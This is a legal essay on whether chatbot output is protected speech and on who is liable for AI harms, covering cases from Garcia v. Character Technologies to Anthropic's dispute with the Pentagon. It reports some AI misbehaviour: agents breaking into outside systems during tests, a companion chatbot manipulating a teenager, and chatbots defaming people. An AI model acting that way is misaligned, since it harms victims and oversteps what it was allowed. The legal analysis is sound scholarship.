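In American copyright law, a picture that no human made has no author, so anyone may copy it. Whether the government may ban the picture is a separate First Amendment question. The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures and officials, because an order to pay damages for words can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. Companies therefore rely on it when private individuals sue them over what a chatbot wrote.

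Three parties might hold a free-speech right in a chatbot's output. The company that built it might claim the answers as its own speech, as a newspaper does with its articles. The user might claim a right to read them. The AI system might claim a right to produce them, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds no precedent for giving First Amendment rights to individual non-humans. The disputes since 2023 have been about the rights of companies and users, though headlines often suggest otherwise. In a lawsuit over the chatbot service Character.AI, the company relied on the rights of its human users, but *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, a July 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, lists it as one of two lawsuits in which companies claimed speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker".

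### Newsrooms and seashells

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) concedes that current AI programs are not people and have no constitutional rights. It bases its case for protecting their output on the rights of the people around the program.

A company's free-speech claim rests on the choices it makes in building a model. It picks the training material and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others. Volokh and his co-authors compare this to a publisher who hires reporters and sets up a newsroom. EFF gives the example of a company that tells its human raters to reward answers that accept the scientific consensus on climate change, or answers that deny it, so that the finished chatbot tends to favor that position.

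The argument that chatbot output is the company's speech may protect too much, as Volokh and his co-authors admit. Hiring, firing and budgeting also affect what a company publishes, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects all of that. Another difficulty is that nobody at the company has written a particular answer, or even seen it. Volokh and his co-authors mention the law professor Dan Burk, who compares chatbot output to shapes in clouds or the sound in a seashell, which people find meaningful though nobody put a meaning there. They reply that, unlike clouds, chatbots are designed by companies to produce text that people will understand. They leave the company's claim as a hard question, but think courts may never need to answer it because users have rights too.

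Users sometimes need a chatbot to speak, as when someone drafts a letter to a newspaper with one. Several federal appeals courts have protected people who film the police in public, even though filming comes before any speech. But Volokh and his co-authors put the most weight on the user's role as a reader.

### Foreign propaganda and the price of medicine

Under a 1962 law, the US Post Office held foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it violated the addressees' rights, so they did not have to show that the senders had any. Justice William Brennan noted in a concurrence that the senders were foreign governments, whose own claim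 to constitutional protection was doubtful.

The other main precedent is *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the drug-price case that Justice Powell relied on in *Bellotti* two years later. The Court protected pharmacists' advertisements even though their motive was to make money, because a customer's interest in the price might be "as keen, if not keener by far" than her interest in the most urgent political debate. In both main precedents, the people who wanted to receive the message sued.

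Volokh and his co-authors also compare AI output to the work of dead authors. Courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet a government that banned Aristotle would violate the rights of people who want to read him. The paper applies the same reasoning to an imagined state law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would deprive readers of arguments they might have found persuasive, whoever or whatever composed them.

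On this view, the footnote about Blackie the talking cat does not prevent chatbot output from being protected speech, because the judges denied rights to the cat without considering whether a passer-by had a right to hear him (Dobson Santiago 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*).

The obvious objection is that humans wrote the propaganda and the advertisements. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* accepts that listeners have rights but compares a chatbot's text to a falling tree, which does not become a speaker because someone hears the crash. Dobson Santiago would ask instead whether what reached the reader carried meaning. His test distinguishes the tree from the chatbot better than the objection does. Someone who hears the crash learns only that a tree has fallen, but someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments against an income tax gets arguments she can weigh as she would those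 in a leaflet.

A more awkward precedent is the 2011 ruling that upheld a ban on campaign spending by temporary foreign residents. The law professor Lawrence Lessig takes it to mean that political speech is not protected just because it has listeners. Volokh and his co-authors answer that the ruling follows from special rules about foreigners and elections, and that *Lamont* still governs everything else. They are probably right about its scope, but the ruling does show that a court may let the government keep a message from the public if there is a good enough reason to exclude a particular kind of speaker. Many legislators think they have such a reason for AI.

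### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, worries that free speech protection could block laws meant to stop AI systems from helping people make viruses or attack power grids. Such laws have to restrict what the systems produce. If that output is protected speech, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail that test. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) considers each possible speaker and rejects them all.

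Salib argues that a chatbot's output is not the company's speech, because the company did not set out to convey anything in particular. A video game designer can tell a personal story through the game, but a general chatbot is valuable because it can produce almost anything, including opinions its makers would reject. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for its favourite number, there are infinitely many possible answers, and hardly any of them would be the programmer's own favourite. Salib compares the answers to a child's remarks, which are not the parents' speech.

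Salib argues that the user is not speaking either, because she asked a question to get something she had not thought of. He also argues that the AI system is not speaking in the constitutional sense, because the First Amendment protects only humans under American jurisdiction. For corporations, he relies on the derivative theory, reading *Citizens United* to mean that a company's rights come from the people in it. On that theory, text that is no human's speech cannot become protected speech just because a company owns the machine that produced it.

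Lawfare compares other arguments for the same conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that nobody knows what a model will produce until it has produced it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that the models have no intention to communicate. These are good arguments against a company that claims the words as its own, but much weaker ones against a reader who claims a right to read them, because a reader can want to read something that nobody intended.

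Salib accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in receiving AI output, just as they have one in hearing foreigners abroad, and in using AI as a tool for their own speech. He thinks this interest gets weaker protection, such as intermediate scrutiny, which gives the government more room to regulate when its purpose is not to suppress ideas.

Salib and Volokh are closer than the title of Salib's article suggests. They agree that the system has no right and that the reader has some right, but disagree about how much regulation the reader's right can block. *Lamont* supports Volokh where a law singles out ideas, since the Court did not treat the addressees' claim as a minor one. Salib's approach is more persuasive for a law against, say, working instructions for a nerve agent, where the government is concerned with what someone will do in a laboratory rather than what readers will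 believe.

### Justice Barrett's question

The Supreme Court has come closest to the subject in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media companies remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a company deciding what to show in its feed is making expressive choices, much like a newspaper editor.

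Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and wrote separately about a hypothetical platform whose owners hand content moderation to an AI tool. They tell it only to remove hateful posts, and it uses a language model to decide what is hateful. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being with First Amendment rights has then made a choice about what to say.

Her question concerns the company's right, but readers might have a right to see the posts whatever the answer. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, nevertheless proposes to base the whole law of AI speech on its connection to humans. Courts would look at how much of the training data people wrote, how many generations of AI-written text separate a model from human sources, and whether human prompts shape the results. He thinks current chatbots still have this connection but that it could one day be lost. The test would be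 very hard to apply, since few companies could trace an answer back to its sources, and two chatbots could give a reader the same paragraph with only one chatbot's output protected.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate and sexualised exchanges with a companion chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, for wrongful death and for selling a defective product, among other claims.

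The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment entitled its users to read the chatbot's messages and that courts had long rejected similar lawsuits over books, films and games. Its lawyers compared the chatbot's characters with computer-controlled characters in video games and with people on social media, according to *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin.

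On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company behind Character A.I. could assert its users' rights, as sellers often do for their customers. But she refused to dismiss the case, because at that stage the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. In the passages that Courthouse News quotes, she wrote that the decision "turns on how Character A.I. is similar to the other mediums", and found that the company had listed similar media without explaining the similarity. She also wrote that the defendants had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

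According to Dobson Santiago, Conway drew on Barrett's question from *Moody*. If so, she delayed a claim based on the users' right because of a doubt about the company's own right. This is odd, since she had just accepted that the company was speaking for its users. Dobson Santiago notes that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, though the court would not yet call the chatbot's output speech.

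But the claim the judge accepted is also strange. The user whose exchanges were at issue was Sewell, and the company was invoking its users' right to read against his mother, who was suing over his death. A company does not necessarily want what is good for its customers. A court that lets companies assert their users' rights might reasonably ask whether the users would agree, and the answer could differ between an adult looking up a recipe and a child in distress.

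Conway let the product-design claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for those claims, without holding that it was one.

The ruling had many critics. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) found it surprising and unfortunate. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, warns that if AI output is not speech, a government could order chatbots to praise it or to stay silent about slavery. He thinks even readers who dislike AI companies should care, because the right at stake is theirs. He adds that calling a chatbot a product does not help the argument that its output isn't speech, since a book is a product too.

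Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the request. Federal defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Conway denied the request, and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

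### Every product that uses words

If readers have a right to whatever a chatbot writes, a company could invoke that right against nearly any rule about chatbots. Critics of modern free-speech law call this its *Lochner* problem, after a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. For about three decades, judges used freedom of contract against laws protecting workers and consumers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court used the First Amendment to strike down what many people had thought of as a privacy law, a Vermont restriction on selling records that showed which drugs doctors prescribed.

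Dobson Santiago would apply the reader's right only to text that communicates ideas or information, leaving how the system works open to regulation. Under that rule, the First Amendment would block a legal claim over the content of the output, such as a particular political opinion, but not a claim over the system's design, such as one that a company released a sexualised chatbot to minors without checking their ages.

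Courts have made similar distinctions before. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a mushroom guide as a defective product after two people relied on it and became seriously ill. The court said aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, were different because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

Chatbots are hard to classify as either products or speech, as Dobson Santiago recognises. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever is in its manual. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the messages are the defect, and a rule against that design is nearly a rule against those words. Some cases would still be easy, because an age check, a limit on hours of use, or a duty to alert a human when a user talks about suicide does not forbid any idea. A rule that chatbots may not express affection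 would be much closer to censorship, and judges would have to decide whether it was really aimed at a feeling or a sales technique.

### False accusations against a radio host and an activist

Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia judge ruled on a different kind of claim. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely named him as an embezzler when a journalist asked it about a lawsuit.

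Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. The statement had no defamatory meaning in the circumstances, Walters could not show the necessary fault, and he could recover no damages. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice under the First Amendment, meaning that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

Cason gave OpenAI the protection that a newspaper would have had and treated ChatGPT's output much like an article, without needing to decide whether it was speech. The standard also favors an AI company more than a newspaper, because a journalist knows what the newspaper printed and how carefully it was checked, while nobody at OpenAI knew the disputed sentence existed until someone complained. A company would be in a weaker position if someone had told it about a false answer and it had done nothing.

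Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further in Delaware. He sued Google in October 2025, saying that Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot, had falsely described him as a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents and left the questions specific to AI for later.

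One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams thought it too early to rule out that the tool "can review and understand its own programming", but she was only deciding whether to let the case continue, at a stage when judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. The chatbot's answer is poor evidence, because language models readily produce confident explanations of their own behaviour that have little connection to how the company built them. Another court might still cite her remark as a finding about what AI systems can do, as later judges cited Waite's.

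Defamation cases also show why a company might prefer to rely on its users' rights. If Google called Bard's answers its own speech, it would be claiming the statements over which Starbuck is suing. A company that defends readers' right to see the answers does not have to say whose words they are. This defence is less useful in defamation cases, because readers have no recognised right to false accusations. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks AI output is probably protected but that defamation law still applies to it.

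### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. The widow of one of those killed later sued OpenAI in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raised the First Amendment. The widow replied that free speech could not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In July 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review described the case as still in its early stages.

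This suit is a harder case for the reader's right than *Garcia*. The reader here was the killer, and his interest in getting help with a murder counts for nothing. OpenAI would have to rely on its other users, who ask about guns, buildings or crowds for ordinary reasons and might get worse answers if the company had to treat every such question as a threat. That argument is serious, but it concerns what the company could reasonably have been expected to notice, and a court can consider it under ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether the answers were speech.

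### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the Florida cases, Character Technologies and OpenAI sought First Amendment protection from claims by people who had suffered harm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has invoked the First Amendment against the government in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude.

American defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, insisted that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without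 the restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on 3 March. They rested on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington.

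In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington, Anthropic accepts at the outset that the department may choose its own suppliers, but accuses the government of retaliating against it for protected expression. Its complaint in California adds a claim of viewpoint discrimination. Anthropic did not argue that this was compelled speech, in which the government forces someone to express a message, though people could easily take it for that.

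Outside groups made the argument closest to compelled speech. In a brief joined by EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups, FIRE (2026) argues that Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are expressive. On this view, demanding that Anthropic remove the limits meant demanding that it change what Claude can be made "to say, analyze, and refuse". The brief cites the 1943 ruling that public schools cannot make children salute the flag.

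The comparison with the flag salute is flawed because the child objected to saying the words herself, whereas nobody would have taken a military analysis produced by Claude for a statement of Anthropic's beliefs. The two prohibitions were also only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department was using the model. The argument would be stronger if the government ordered a company to retrain a model until it stopped refusing certain requests, because the government would then be dictating the kind of choice that Volokh and his co-authors compare to running a newsroom.

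### Two courts on the same refusal

Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, dated 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin assessed retaliation by asking whether Anthropic had done something the First Amendment protects, whether the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from doing it again, and whether the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response.

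Lin answered yes to all three questions. She found that Amodei's statements about autonomous weapons and surveillance concerned a matter of great public importance, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. In its own memorandum, the department attributed the increased risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the company had received a top-secret clearance and, apart from the dispute over the restrictions, only praise for Claude's performance. Government lawyers had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

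The appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September and ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas agreed the company's advocacy was protected speech. But he found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

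Katsas was applying a broader statute, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, even without bad motives. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" meant something secret and hostile, like the other verbs in the statute, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

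Lin's account of the motive is more convincing on the evidence she describes, because the government said in writing that the press statements had increased the risk. But the two judges were reviewing separate designations, and Katsas had less need to ask why the government acted once he found that the statute covered what Anthropic does.

FIRE treats training as the way Anthropic expresses its values, while Katsas treats it as what makes the company a risk. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company that stresses how closely it controls a model in order to claim the output as its speech also gives evidence to regulators and to plaintiffs such as Starbuck.

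Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court decided whether Claude's output is speech. Lin did not need to, because Amodei's own statements were enough to support her decision.

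### What a reader's right would do for an AI system

Suppose a state bars chatbots from discussing abortion, an example from Volokh and his co-authors. A user sues, or the company sues on her behalf, and a court strikes down the law. The ruling upholds the right of the user or the company, but the chatbot can keep answering questions about abortion, as it could if it held the right itself.

An AI system is in some ways better protected by its readers' right to receive its output than by a right of its own. To enforce its own right, the system would need someone to sue on its behalf, as Naruto the monkey did, and the judge would have to consider whether it could hold rights at all. A reader already has standing to sue and needs no theory of AI personhood. A legislature also could not remove the reader's right by declaring that AI systems are not persons, because the right belongs to the reader.

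A speaker in a discussion published by FIRE describes the same effect from the company's side. He thinks all nine Supreme Court justices would say that machines have no First Amendment rights. But he says freedom of the press means that "Ben Franklin is free to operate the press", not that the press itself is free, and a company that builds an autonomous machine and chooses not to interfere with it may be in Franklin's position.

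Franklin, however, knew what he was printing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* presents a hypothetical in which Stephen Thaler, who filed the DABUS patent applications, uses his Creativity Machine to influence an election. He tells it to take down all politicians who want to regulate AI, and it chooses the targets, writes thousands of attacks and posts them. A state bans autonomous AI electioneering, and Thaler sues.

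Thaler contributed only one sentence, so his claim that the attacks are his own speech is about as weak as a claim that he painted the picture his machine made. Voters have a separate claim, because *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* recognize their interest in hearing political arguments whatever the source. A court that applied those cases literally would protect the campaign even if Thaler had died the day after he started it. A state would do better to ban the fake accounts or require a label identifying the posts as machine-made. Volokh and his co-authors accept that some disclosure rules for AI may be constitutional.

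Protecting chatbot output through the speech rights of companies and users has limits that a right held by the system would not. The First Amendment binds governments, so it does not stop a company from retraining a chatbot, narrowing its answers or deleting it, and a user who preferred the old version cannot use her right as a reader to get it back. The company's speech right would even work against the system. If Anthropic's choices about what Claude refuses are protected expression, so is a decision to change them, and a law requiring companies to preserve a model's opinions would violate the company's right. Nobody could have sued on Claude's behalf if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

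Readers' right to receive speech also does not protect messages that no person reads, such as those between two companies' AI agents negotiating with each other. A state could regulate those messages much more freely, unless one of the companies persuaded a court that they were its own speech.

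## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, 2024–2026

A company sued over its chatbot can argue that the chatbot's words were protected speech, or that the chatbot caused the harm on its own. If a court accepted the second defence, the victim would have a claim only against software that owns nothing. The company's effort to protect itself would also have brought the chatbot closer to being a legal person, because answering for one's own wrongs is one of the abilities in Kurki's bundle.

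Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that if the law made software a legal person, people would use it to shield themselves from liability claims they would otherwise face.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the same site gave the airline's actual rule, that nobody could apply after travelling. Air Canada refused to refund him, and he claimed the difference, which he put at $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024).

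The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect presenting the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. On 14 February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

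People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as the case in which an airline claimed that its chatbot was a person. The airline did not quite go that far. The phrase "separate legal entity" came from tribunal member Christopher Rivers's summary of its argument. The airline's own wording, which grouped the chatbot with its agents and employees, would not have helped it, because an employer is normally liable for wrongs its agents and employees commit at work. To avoid liability, Air Canada needed to show that the chatbot was something like an independent business, and it offered no evidence for that.

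Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. The decision does not bind any court, and it did not make Air Canada automatically responsible for every chatbot mistake. A company that could show careful testing might argue that one rare wrong answer was not negligence.

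### Whose words are they?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, US law does not treat a website as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider". If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The law defines an information content provider as "any person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

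A company whose model wrote an accusation seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, and Character Technologies did not rely on it in the *Garcia* case. No American appeals court appears to have settled the point. When a chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word, the page's author might count as the other provider that Section 230 requires. Otherwise, the only candidate is the chatbot itself. A lawyer could try to call it an "entity", a term the law does not define, but that would be the argument Rivers rejected in *Moffatt*. A court that accepted it would recognise an AI system as the source of its own words, to the benefit of its maker.

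Free-speech defences make Section 230 harder to use. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge in a video that the app had recommended to her. A federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression rather than information from somebody else, so Section 230 did not protect them. By the same reasoning, a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own speech would struggle to argue that they came from another provider. The company can avoid this problem by relying instead on readers' right to receive the answers.

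Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. A Munich court applying German law temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, the technology news site Techdirt reported in July 2026. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of links to other people's pages.

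Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does cover. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that it protects companies from liability but not from being sued. A company whose Section 230 defence is rejected early in a case therefore cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), a lawyer at EFF, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that websites will have to pay for long lawsuits they would eventually win. The case was about social media, not AI-generated text.

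### Immunity in return for publishing

Some legislators have proposed new protections from liability for AI developers. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which concerns professionals who use AI in their work. Under the bill, if a doctor follows a treatment plan that a model got wrong, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

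In exchange, the developer would have to publish the model's training data sources, test results, intended uses and known failures, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. VentureBeat reports that a developer would lose the shield if it acted recklessly or failed to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. This exchange makes sense when the professional can check the model's work, but much less sense when the model notices things the professional would miss. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027.

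Illinois's SB 3444, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, goes much further. It covers "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model (one of the most powerful systems, which take enormous computing power or money to train) would not be liable for such harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50's summary, a developer could meet these publishing requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

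The definition of critical harm also includes disasters in which a model, acting without meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In those cases, a developer that was only ordinarily careless would owe the victims nothing, and there may be nobody else to sue.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. As of April, the bill's official record showed no action since 18 February, when it went to a panel on AI and social media.

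Companies can already protect themselves from the cost of AI harm in two ways without any new law. A developer can use contracts to make the businesses that build products on its model bear the cost of any claims. A firm can also exploit limited liability by putting risky work into thinly funded companies, as in Zucca's example of the delivery business.

### Barring the excuse

California has taken the opposite approach from SB 3444. Under its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

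Suppose a landlord's AI agent cancels a building's heating contract in January, without instructions, and the pipes burst. Under AB 316, the landlord cannot use the defence that the agent acted by itself. He can use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. He could therefore argue that nobody would have expected an agent to cancel the heating, which is close to the forbidden defence and might succeed. The law is still an improvement, because the court will ask what the landlord knew about such agents and what limits he set.

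The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote for states to adopt, would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by AI. Victims would not need to prove that anybody was careless, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

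The bill's thresholds, which include 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, are close to those in SB 3444. Suppose a frontier model causes an accident that kills 150 people, and its developer was careless but not reckless. Under SB 3444, the developer would pay nothing if it had published its reports. Under ordinary negligence law, the families would win if they could prove the carelessness, which might require years of access to the company's records. Under the model bill, they would win without proving it.

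The model bill also addresses two older ways of avoiding liability. It would cancel contracts that make other businesses cover a frontier developer's liability, and it would extend liability to companies that control the developer's work from day to day, though not to passive investors. It would also declare that an AI model is not a legal person and cannot bear responsibility. The drafters evidently thought a company might otherwise try to shift its liability to the model.

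### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless.

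According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to behave unexpectedly remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Air Canada's argument would therefore not help a manufacturer facing this kind of claim in the EU. If a system is so complicated that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, and a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, though the manufacturer can try to disprove it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's European representative, but not from the AI system itself.

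Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damaged property and lost personal data. Moffatt could not use it to recover his air fare. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is a software defect or content, much as the Ninth Circuit had to classify the mushroom guide.

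In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, which companies can bring as well as people. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant safety duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

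*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents renewed the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. It includes an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. It quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

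### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had intruded on other organisations' computer systems during the companies' own tests. The federal hacking law punishes only intentional access, and under the Ninth Circuit's August ruling in the Perplexity case, an AI agent cannot be the offender. According to Techdirt, a person does the accessing, but it is hard to work out which one.

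When an AI agent enters a stranger's computer during a test, there may be nobody guilty of a crime. The staff who started the agent did not intend it to do so, and the agent itself cannot commit the crime. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns for itself, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and nobody else is left to blame.

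UETA closes this gap for contracts by attributing the intention to whoever uses the program. Criminal law generally does not fill in a missing intention this way, with good reason, since it can send people to prison.

In his Techdirt article, Mike Masnick rejects the idea that the agents went "rogue". He argues that they did what the companies asked, which was to reach a goal by whatever means worked. This makes the gap look smaller, because a firm that gives such an instruction cannot be very surprised if an agent causes harm. But that lack of surprise is evidence of carelessness or recklessness, and the hacking law requires more than carelessness.

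The victims could sue for negligence instead, arguing that the company should have kept its test better contained. But American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, which makes up most of the cost of an intrusion. The hacking law lets victims sue, but expressly not over the negligent design of software. Still, each intrusion that becomes public makes it harder for a company to call the next one unforeseeable.

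The Trump administration has relied on existing law to deal with harm caused by AI systems. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would be more effective than new rules. She also reports that there are few precedents on who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent, and that both the developer and the customer may have shaped what the agent did. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told Congress that existing law will work well in some respects but may penalise the wrong people and leave victims uncompensated. It added that courts may respond slowly because they are limited to the facts of each case.

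The law professor Gabriel Weil also objects to relying on ordinary damages in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose an intrusion costs the victim $200,000 to clean up, but the same failure could easily have shut down a power grid. Under ordinary damages, the company pays $200,000. If the grid had failed, the damage would have been far more than the company could pay, so either way it doesn't face the full cost of the risk it took. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in the small case to reflect the disaster that could have happened. After the intrusions, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) called for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

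### Bills that would close the gap

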